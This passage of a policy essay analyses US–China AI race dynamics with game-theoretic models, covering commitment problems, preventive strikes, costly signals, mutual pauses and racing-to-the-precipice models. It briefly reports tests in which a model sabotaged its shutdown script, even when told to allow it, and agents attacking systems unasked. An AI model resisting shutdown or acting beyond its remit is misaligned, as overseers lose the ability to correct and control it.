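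Powell finds this mechanism behind several seemingly different kinds of war, all of which he traces to large, rapid shifts in power. To avoid war, the temporarily stronger side must be promised at least as much as it could lock in by force. Powell argues that if the shift is large and fast enough, its adversary is certain to want to break that promise later. A first-strike advantage has the same effect, as Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain in discussing Powell's work. If A has a 0.7 chance of winning when it strikes first and a 0.4 chance when B does, holding back even briefly is equivalent to a sudden shift in power that lowers A's chance from 0.7 to 0.4. Jervis's first variable can therefore create a commitment problem even between states whose overall strength is not changing.

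Long civil wars suggest that people do fight even when they understand each other. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years each side usually understands the other's abilities and resolve quite accurately. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. Private information is a poor explanation for the later years of these wars, though this does not prove that broken promises kept them going.

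Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, add a reason to fight that applies even when the balance of power is not shifting. Rivals who cannot make binding agreements about arms must keep paying for them as long as peace lasts, while a victory might end the expense. Suppose two equal states share a yearly prize of 1 and each spends 0.2 a year on arms, leaving each with 0.3. A war would destroy one year's prize, after which the winner would keep everything and need no arms. Over two years, peace gives each state 0.6 and war gives each an expected 0.5. Over three years, peace gives 0.9 and war gives 1.0. Caring about the future makes conflict more attractive here, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it helps to sustain a pause. If an AI race costs both sides a great deal every year, a patient government could be tempted to try to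 win it.

One way out of the example with A and B is for B to make a concession in advance. If B handed over something worth between 0.1 and 0.3 today and conceded 0.5 later, both sides would do better than by fighting, provided that B had that much to give. Another way out is a smaller shift. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that large and rapid economic shifts are extremely rare. AI could be an exception if AI systems speed up their own improvement, but Fearon points out that new ideas still have to pass through engineering and production before they change anyone's military power.

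The third way out is to limit the shift by agreement, and verification could help a great deal with this. If B accepted a cap on its advance that kept A's chance of winning at 0.55, B would later be willing to concede up to 0.65, and A would no longer need to fight today. B would also gain, since it could count on at least 0.35 instead of 0.2. B might still want to break the cap later, but if inspectors caught the breach early, A would still be strong enough to respond. Monitoring can therefore support a promise to limit the capabilities that decide who gets the prize, even though it cannot bind anyone to a promise about how to divide it.

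### Attacks on a rival's AI programme

The most dangerous way to act on a commitment problem is a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival before it becomes too strong. Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues lists possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the researchers who build them. The means include missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination.

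Mueller argues that an AI race can lead to such an attack only if a government becomes frightened or ambitious enough to consider it and deterrence then fails. Mueller therefore concentrates on deterrence, and sees three ways to strengthen it. A state can harden or disperse its facilities so that attacks are less likely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or being open about its work. These approaches partly conflict, since a state cannot both fully protect its data centres and leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Threats of retaliation also work poorly against attackers who expect to remain anonymous.

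Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that preventive war will happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either of them starting a war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take the same risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and they also fear that a race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

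In the example, nuclear weapons make open war far too dangerous for A to choose, but sabotage that A can deny carries less risk. Small covert attacks are therefore more likely than an open strike, and the main danger is that one of them escalates. Mueller also suggests that China might not want to attack at all, because it could let American companies make the breakthroughs and then use spies in their laboratories to copy them.

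Whether leaders expect AI to bring dominance matters more here than whether it would. Mueller therefore advises the country in the lead not to oversell AI's military potential. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that it already has.

### Signals of restraint

A leading state could also try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear. Words alone are not enough, because an aggressive government would say the same things. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has developed the standard answer, which is to reassure rivals through costly signals. These are actions that an untrustworthy state would hesitate to take, such as a large cut in its forces.

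Patell and Guest ask whether this could work for a United States that was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the lasting ability to get its way against every rival. The main difficulty they find is that the advantage is so valuable. Suppose a preventive war would do the United States 10 units of harm, and exploiting its advantage would be worth 100 units to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would accept up to 10 units of harm to avoid the war. An aggressive government would accept up to 110, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance of domination. An aggressive government pretending to be restrained would therefore accept any harm that a restrained one would, so accepting it doesn't show which kind of government it is.

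A penalty that the United States would suffer only if it broke its word works better, because it changes what an aggressive government would want to do. In this example the penalty would have to be at least 100, and damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that severe. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country would have little need for anyone's good opinion.

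Patell and Guest think material collateral is more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But a state with powerful AI might become so rich that it could afford the loss, or might take the chips back by force. Another option is to build AI systems that refuse to help subjugate other countries. Rivals would have to verify that the known systems would refuse and would not help design a more obedient successor, and that no secret systems existed.

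Patell and Guest conclude that a credible commitment is difficult, and may require technical breakthroughs, if rivals are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it against them. If rivals are unsure on both counts, which Patell and Guest consider more realistic, several modest measures together might reassure them enough to prevent an attack. The reassurance would only have to last until the rivals caught up or the situation otherwise changed.

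This verdict is a problem for those who expect better information to calm the race, because the favourable case depends partly on uncertainty. If a forecast convinced Beijing that an American breakthrough was close and would be decisive, the manageable problem would become the hard one. A forecast that such dominance was impossible would have the opposite effect. Restraint is also mainly a way to avoid war, and a country could sincerely promise it while racing as fast as before. The promise might still slow the race indirectly, because a rival that did not expect to be crushed would have less reason to cut corners.

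### Making defense dominant

Another response is to change the technology so that states have less to fear. *Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) proposes using advanced AI to design and build defensive systems on a huge scale, with verification that they cannot attack. This would move the rivals from the upper left cell of Jervis's table to the lower right. It would also redirect the race without stopping it, since weapons companies and intelligence agencies could apply much of what they had learned to defense.

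Drexler believes that governments overlook this option because they assume it is impossible. A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, made a similar omission. It compared the results if Britain built railways near the Persian–Afghan border, if Russia did, and if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would.

Drexler gives mutual defense a value of 95 to each side. A side that achieves dominance gets 100 and the loser gets −100, so if both sides race for dominance, each gambles between those two outcomes. Drexler concludes that informed and mutually confident states would choose defense. But these payoffs describe a prisoner's dilemma. A state that expects its rival to choose defense can still gain 5 points by seeking dominance, and one that expects its rival to seek dominance must do the same or end up with −100. Modest verification can remove the temptation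 to cheat on mutual defense. If a state caught in time ends up in an even gamble worth 0 on average, a detection chance of just over 5 per cent makes cheating unprofitable. Drexler admits, however, that the figures may undervalue the satisfaction of defeating an enemy or recovering sacred territory.

The engineering is also uncertain. Patell and Guest examine the active shield, an earlier version of Drexler's idea in which a weapon can fire only in response to aggression. Rivals would have to believe that the owner could not remove the restriction and had no large stock of ordinary weapons. The owner would have reason to trigger the shield by faking an attack, and the enemy would have reason to hide a real attack from it. A simpler restriction, such as a missile that disables itself over a particular country's territory, would be easier to check because the weapon would only need to detect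 its own location.

Nuclear weapons make it dangerous to move from deterrence to defense. Jervis points out that when each side's safety depends on its ability to retaliate, a system that protects cities is an offensive weapon, because its owner could attack without fearing retaliation. A country that completed an effective shield first would remove its rival's deterrent, so the rival would have a reason to strike before the shield was finished.

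## Different tolerance for risk and the fear of a rival's victory

If the skeptics' third premise is right and leaders differ in how much they fear losing, one government may stop in response to an excellent forecast of catastrophe while another keeps racing.

### When it pays to join a race

Suppose a rival is already racing and a leader has to decide whether to join in. To this leader, winning safely is worth 1, a rival's victory −*L*, a catastrophe −*C* and the present situation 0. If the leader holds back, a catastrophe happens with probability *p* and otherwise the rival wins. The leader can then expect

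−*pC* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Joining in gives the leader a chance *w* of winning but adds Δ*p* to the risk of catastrophe. The rival wins in the remaining cases, so the leader can expect

*w* − (*p* + Δ*p*)*C* − (1 − *p* − Δ*p* − *w*)*L*.

Subtracting the first expression from the second eliminates *p*, and joining pays when

*w*(1 + *L*) > Δ*p*(*C* − *L*).

The left side is the benefit of turning some defeats into victories. The right side weights each added chance of catastrophe by only the difference between *C* and *L*, because a leader who held back would have faced defeat anyway.

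With *w* = 0.4 and Δ*p* = 0.2, a leader for whom *L* is 1 races unless *C* exceeds 5, and one for whom *L* is 5 races unless *C* exceeds 17. If both put *C* at 10, they choose differently even when they agree on every probability. The leader with the lower *L* would stop if racing added more than about 9 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, while the other would stop only if it added more than 48.

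If *L* is at least as large as *C*, the right side is zero or negative, so the leader joins however dangerous the race is, as long as there is some chance of winning. Skeptics conclude that no forecast can make such a leader hold back alone. The same conclusion can hold when *L* is smaller than *C*. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so with *w* fixed at 0.4 the added risk cannot exceed 0.6. If *C* is 10, a leader whose *L* is above 5.6 will then join whatever the forecast.

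A forecast may still affect how fast such a leader goes. Suppose a more careful programme would lower the chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.3 and the added risk from 0.2 to 0.05. A leader with an *L* of 5 would prefer the careful programme to racing at full speed once *C* exceeded 9, but would prefer holding back to racing at full speed only once *C* exceeded 17. Only a leader who considers defeat nearly as bad as catastrophe, or worse, has no reason to be cautious.

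### What leaders and developers have said

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this situation the "suicide region". Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Public statements from 2025 and 2026 often express fear of the rival, but less often show that the speaker also accepts the danger.

American officials have mostly played down the danger. In February 2025 Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. On 13 September 2026 a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins", and that he said critics were raising "things that won't happen". Two days later Mike Johnson,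 the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Because Trump does not expect a catastrophe, his answer does not show that he would prefer one to a Chinese victory.

Some commentators accept the danger and still want to race. In the Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who wants people to be as careful as humanly possible but insists that "we cannot slow down". Dodge and Hochberg describe tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They write that such systems are developing "a mind of their own", but still conclude that the United States should go as quickly as possible.

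The position of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, is harder to classify. In September 2026, he called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), objects that the same essay calls China a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anyone who means this considers a catastrophe worse than a rival's victory, and would stop if the forecast were bad enough.

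Chinese officials have put another danger first. On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on six risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). According to a Ukrainian news report, *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), he was most worried that "hostile forces" would use AI to spread rumours and stir up social division. He also warned that countries with a lead in AI might cite national security to restrict technology and monopolize industry standards. This last warning is the Chinese counterpart of the American fear of losing, although monopolized standards would be much less serious than military defeat.

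Developers in China can feel the same pressure. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match or surpass his own specialist work within a year, calls the arms race cruel and sees no choice but to join it. He especially does not want Amodei's company, Anthropic, to control the most advanced AI, while Amodei fears that China will get there first.

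### Red or dead

People had this argument about nuclear weapons, under the slogans "better dead than red" and "better red than dead". In 1958 the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated it in the American magazine *The New Leader*. Russell wanted both sides to disarm under controls. If the Soviet Union refused, he would have had the West disarm alone, even if that led to communist domination, because a tyranny might improve or fall but humanity could not recover from extinction. Hook believed that freedom was worth the risk of war. He also thought that if an enemy knew the West would fight, it would probably never force the West to choose between war and surrender.

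Four years later, during the Cuban missile crisis, two allies actually faced this choice. On 26 October 1962, Fidel Castro wrote to Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded Cuba, the Soviet Union should not let them strike first with nuclear weapons and should eliminate the danger for good. Khrushchev replied on 30 October that this would have started a thermonuclear world war. The two men shared an ideology and an enemy, and both could see what such a war would do to Cuba. Castro seems to have been more willing to accept that. But he expected an invasion to lead to an American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, so they may also have disagreed about the odds of such an attack.

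In a speech in Seattle in November 1961, President Kennedy criticized people at both extremes who thought that Americans had "to be either Red or dead". He wanted the United States to stay armed and also negotiate. His government and Khrushchev's agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, though neither had come to think better of the other's political system.

### A pause that both sides keep

Kennedy's point applies to the AI race, because the inequality compares racing only with holding back alone. If a leader's *L* and *C* are both 5, no forecast could justify holding back alone. In a contested race, this leader has a 0.4 chance of winning, a 0.2 chance of catastrophe and a 0.4 chance of losing, so racing has an expected value of 0.4 − 1 − 2 = −2.6. Holding back while the rival races is worth −5, but a mutual pause that preserves the present situation is worth 0. This leader will race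 if there is no treaty, but should be eager to have one.

Fear of the rival strengthens the case for a pause that the rival keeps, because a larger *L* makes the contested race worse and leaves the value of such a pause unchanged. A larger *L* also makes cheating more frightening, but the treaty doesn't have to be perfect. If the rival has a chance *s* of breaking the pause in secret and winning, the pause is worth −5*s*, which is better than the race's −2.6 as long as *s* is below 52 per cent. A leader who demands near certainty from inspectors is comparing the treaty with a world in which the rival isn't racing, when the actual alternative is a contested race.

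Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that most people who want to pause AI development want a mutual pause. It quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which wants a treaty that China would have to sign too. Johnson's objection to a moratorium is therefore a good argument against stopping alone, but not against a treaty that reliably stops China as well.

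A leader might still refuse such a treaty out of confidence. If the chance of winning were 0.9, the chance of catastrophe 0.02 and the chance of defeat 0.08, the race would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.4 to the same leader, which is better than a pause. Trump's remarks in September fit this pattern, since he said the United States was ahead and dismissed the warnings. Dodge and Hochberg object for a different reason. They expect China to sign a treaty and cheat, and they think nobody could verify compliance. Better monitoring could in principle answer their objection, which is about the size of *s*.

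The most stubborn opponents fear the treaty itself. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The investor Peter Thiel argued in a June 2025 New York Times interview that fear of technologies such as AI could drive people to accept a totalitarian world government, which worries him more than the technologies do. For someone with this view, a mutual pause is worth less than 0. If they consider the authority needed to enforce it worse than −2.6, they will prefer the race, even though the race is dreadful. Perfect verification would not change their preference, and they might see it as part of the threat.

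This belief defeats mutual restraint in a way that fear of China does not. But it applies mainly to a pause that needs a powerful global authority. Two governments that monitored each other's data centres and kept the right to withdraw would create very little global authority. Dodge and Hochberg, who call multilateral AI governance an "attack vector", also object less to global control itself than to a body in which Beijing sets the rules.

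### Values and probabilities

In the inequality, *L* and *C* express values, while *w* and Δ*p* are probabilities. Evidence can change *L* as well as the probabilities, because *L* also depends on predictions about what the rival's victory would bring. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that Amodei asserts more than he demonstrates when he warns of a Chinese lead. The danger depends on which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and on how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count.

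Suppose two leaders both value lasting domination by a rival at −10 and a temporary setback at −1. One thinks a rival's victory has a 90 per cent chance of leading to domination, so *L* is 9.1. The other thinks the chance is 20 per cent, so *L* is 2.8. With *w* = 0.4 and Δ*p* = 0.2, the first races unless *C* exceeds 29.3 and the second unless it exceeds 10.4. If both value a catastrophe at −20, the first races and the second holds back. They have the same values and the same estimates of catastrophe, and differ only in how likely they think domination is. A good study of how long a lead in AI lasts might bring those estimates closer.

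The prediction that the first country to achieve AGI would gain irreversible dominance could be wrong, but it has already influenced policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because of this belief.

The same evidence can raise both the risk of catastrophe and the fear of defeat. In September 2026 Amodei and Brose both started from AI's growing ability to build better AI. Amodei concluded that developers must slow down because the process could outrun their ability to control it, while Brose concluded that the United States must not slow down because a country that fell behind might never catch up. Suppose *C* is 10 and *w* is 0.4, and a new forecast raises Δ*p* from 0.1 to 0.2 and *L* from 1 to 5. Before the forecast, the leader would have held back (0.8 against 0.9). Afterwards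 the leader races (2.4 against 1.0), although racing has become twice as dangerous. But if racing is the only source of danger, the forecast also lowers the value of a contested race from −1.1 to −3.6, which gives the leader much more reason to seek a mutual pause.

Experts disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate for extinction or a comparable disaster was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Smith (2026) reports in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, in September 2026 put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Smith thinks sceptics and China both need to be "properly scared".

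Argument alone may not bring people to agree about the risk from AI. For eight weeks in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were not (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 per cent and the other group's was about 0.1 per cent. Neither had moved much, and little of the disagreement depended on anything they could expect to observe by 2030. If forecasters who are paid to listen to each other stay this far apart, rival governments are unlikely to converge just because an AI system gives them both an estimate of the risk.

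Events seem to change minds more effectively. Amodei writes that he changed his mind about the pace of development within a few months, after AI began to speed up AI research and a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, though his opinion of authoritarian governments had not softened. Official language changed in the same season. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. That same week Trump, who had dismissed the critics in September, said that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Neither statement called for slowing down, and "guardrails" can mean almost anything, so this is weak evidence that either government has changed its plans.

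Values are probably harder to change, but a leader with fixed values can still change course. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Russell wanted it to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless the Soviets accepted international control of the bombs. By 1958 he preferred surrender to nuclear war. He disliked Soviet communism throughout, and said he had changed his position because both sides now had hydrogen bombs and a war could no longer be won.

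Public rhetoric may also harden attitudes. The letter in The Straits Times mentions a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against a common threat. The study did not examine political leaders, but they answer to the public. An American who stresses the Chinese threat to draw attention to AI safety may therefore make it harder to win support for a joint pause.

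## When knowing more about a rival makes a race more dangerous

A government that learns exactly how close its rival has come may drop precautions. This fourth premise of the skeptical case goes further than the others because it implies that accurate information can cause harm. Its best-known support is a short mathematical model.

### Two teams that can see each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *x* between 0 and a maximum µ. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

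A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The leader in the previous section who valued defeat at −5 and catastrophe at −10 would have an enmity of about 0.55.

The table gives the equilibrium risk of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.8, in a race where µ is 1, depending on what the teams know.

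| Capabilities | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 38% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 38% | 50% | 25% |

The 88 per cent comes from the weaker team's chance to overtake. If the stronger team chose a safety of 0.3, it would score 0.6. The weaker team could then win with a safety just below 0.2, which would be worth almost 0.2 to it, whereas letting the stronger team win would be worth only 0.06 (0.3 × 0.2). The stronger team therefore has to lower its safety to 0.125, where the weaker team no longer gains by overtaking. The weaker team would then need a safety below 0.025 to win, and it can get 0.025 by letting the stronger team win. In general, the stronger team's safety is the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

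With a gap of 0.6, the leader can keep its safety at 0.75, so the same openness makes this race safer. Averaged over two teams' possible capabilities, the risk is 38 per cent with no knowledge, 63 per cent with private knowledge and 59 per cent with public knowledge. If µ is 2, so that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less, the figures fall to 0, 27 and 35 per cent. Private knowledge is dangerous mainly when both teams are weak, while public knowledge is dangerous mainly when they are close in capability, and close races remain fairly common as the range of capabilities widens.

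Armstrong and colleagues summarize their result by saying that danger grows with knowledge. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in their model, but making private knowledge public can either reduce or increase the danger. When knowledge is public, adding a team always increases the danger, because the top two teams are then likely to be closer together. This matters for AI because American companies are also racing each other.

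### When a lead does not guarantee victory

In this model, a team with even a microscopic advantage is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, make winning partly a matter of chance. In their race between two states, a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss whatever anyone does. As *m* grows without limit, the earlier model returns. The next table shows the risk of disaster that the revised model implies when both states know both capabilities and the enmity is 0.9.

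| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Risk if the states are equally capable | Risk if one is 0.5 more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 5% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% | 46% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% | 54% |

Two equally capable states each choose a safety level of 2 divided by the product of *m* and the enmity, again up to a maximum of 1. When *m* is 2, they keep every precaution even though they know they are equally capable, because dropping any would raise their chance of winning too little.

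Public information therefore has two opposite effects. Rivals that discover they are far apart may compete less, and rivals that discover they are close may take fewer precautions. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, private knowledge is more dangerous when *m* is below about 6, and public knowledge is more dangerous above that. When *m* is 6, a state that dropped half its precautions would have a 95 per cent chance of beating an equally capable rival that kept all of them. This reversal may be modest, however. With the same values and a race that the better performer always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent whether knowledge is private or public.

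Losers can cause disasters too, for instance by testing an unsafe system in response to the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety. Each state then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, much as with carbon emissions, so it has a reason to take fewer precautions. Less capable states also have a reason to take more, because their precautions now matter even if they lose. The first effect is stronger, so the overall risk of disaster rises whatever the states know about each other. If the loser counts for half, the enmity is 0.9, and states that don't know any state's capabilities, including their own, are already skimping on precautions, they choose 45 per cent less safety than if only the winner mattered.

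The paper's historical cases fit the model loosely. The American government underestimated Soviet progress on satellites, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried to launch its own satellite, failing in December and succeeding in January. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme, and its rivals did not respond by building weapons of their own. These examples show that visible progress can speed up a race, but they are weaker evidence that it makes a race less safe.

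The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and it greatly increased its spending. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. His remark supports sharing information, but the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

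There are other reasons to doubt that states relax when they learn they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap increases the risk if enmity is high. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players chose unsafe moves more often when they were falling behind. The American buildup also continued after Soviet missile weakness came to light in 1961.

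### Ambiguity as the main danger

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody can tell how close anyone is to AGI. Rivals that cannot judge each other's capabilities or intentions assume the worst, and some may strike early for fear of facing a stronger opponent later. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

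Kreps proposes fast development that others can monitor. Companies would keep their designs and training data secret, while governments and competitors could see test results, the amount of computing power used and similar indicators. AGI might also help by simulating how each side would interpret a blockade or a new sanction. States would run their own systems but agree on common test methods and output formats, so that their forecasts would start to converge. Kreps admits that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may end up at a disadvantage.

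Kreps mostly worries about a war that starts from a misjudgment, whereas the race models include only accidents caused by haste. An accurate public estimate could make such a war less likely and such accidents more likely. The early Cold War does not settle the matter, because the superpowers also had real conflicts of interest in Berlin, Korea and Cuba that better information would not have removed.

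Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, thinks speed itself is the problem. Companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test one. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each let the company relax its safeguards if others did. Brundage grants that better procedures explain some of the faster testing. These companies can see much of what their competitors release, so their behaviour gives some support to the fear that close, visible competition erodes safety.

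In an online summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager draw the opposite lesson from the same industry. They note that leading laboratories regularly published capabilities results and still invested heavily in safety, which the older model would not predict. Both observations could be right if AI development was uncertain at first and has become more decisive since.

### How decisive a lead is today

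Which model fits the AI race depends on how large the leading country's lead is and how much a lead is worth. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

Estimates for a single model can differ almost as widely. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, while the tests DeepSeek chose suggested about two months. Some of CAISI's tests were not public, which makes its figure harder to inflate. *How far behind are open models?* finds a similar pattern when comparing open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private tests but by only 4 to 6 on public ones.

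The gap also depends on the task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, roughly matched an American model from the previous December. In cyber tasks, it matched one from February.

Perceptions of the race changed quickly during 2026. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had found the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers still took comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead until the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than the best models at cyber tasks.

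In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A week later, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had taken only 93 days to reach the level of a closed American model.

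These figures are much better evidence of the lead's size than of its value. China has repeatedly reached American levels within months, so no lead has yet settled the contest. But the United States has held first place continuously since 2023, as one would expect if more chips and money reliably produced better models. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and developers understand how resources turn into results. Brundage similarly describes recent AI progress as the product of increasing computing power and data.

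A lead could become much more decisive if AI systems began to improve AI by themselves, since a small lead might then grow quickly. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, that the data published by OpenAI and Anthropic were not strong evidence that this was about to happen. But Denain was struck that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their spending on the company's coding agent every month. On this evidence, a lead of a few months has not been decisive so far, but nobody can be confident that this will remain true.

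### Publishing estimates of a rival's progress

An AI system that could accurately estimate each country's progress would have different effects in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the effect depends on the size of the lead it reports. Suppose, for illustration, that an eight-month lead corresponds to a capability gap of 0.4 and that enmity is 0.8. The leader would then choose a safety level of 0.5. If the reported lead were two months, the leader would choose 0.125. Two sets of tests on the same Chinese model could therefore lead to very different levels of American caution.

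Emery-Xu and colleagues favour disclosure while progress is uncertain and secrecy once a small lead has become highly decisive. They also favour sharing technology with laggards or paying them to stay out of the race. But it is hard to know when to switch from disclosure to secrecy, and two governments might disagree. The one that thought a small lead had become decisive would cut corners first. Kreps's argument supports disclosure in both cases, though mainly as protection against war.

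Much of this information is already public. CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only released models, so an AI-generated assessment would add the most new information by estimating the capabilities of unreleased ones. That could make the race less intense if an unreleased American model was far ahead, or more intense if an unreleased Chinese model had caught up.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that a government considering a slowdown should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed. Part of China's capability comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and part comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. If the American share is large, China might catch up with a slower United States but find it hard to go much further. An eight-month gap would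 then be less frightening than if China's progress were mostly its own.

Information about how decisive a lead would be may matter more than information about the size of the gap. In the second table, two equally capable states face an 89 per cent risk of disaster when *m* is 20 and none when *m* is 2. A convincing forecast that a small lead would decide little could therefore make even a very close race less dangerous, much as technological uncertainty does in Roussel and colleagues' model. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can have the opposite effect.

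Neither model lets the rivals make an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Without a treaty, an estimate showing that two states are nearly level might lead them to cut corners. But they would need the same kind of estimate to tell whether a treaty was working.

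## The missile gap: accurate intelligence and a continued buildup

In September 1961 the US government learned that it was far ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, after almost four years of fearing that it was behind. The United States still added about 1,500 missiles over the next six years, and the Soviet Union later overtook it. If exaggerated fear had been driving the race, the race should have slowed once the US government learned it was ahead.

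### Estimates without photographs

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In October it launched Sputnik. That December, the CIA estimate *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) judged that the missile programme had an extremely high priority and might be on a "crash" basis. It forecast the first 10 missiles by mid-1959 at the latest, and 500 within another two or three years.

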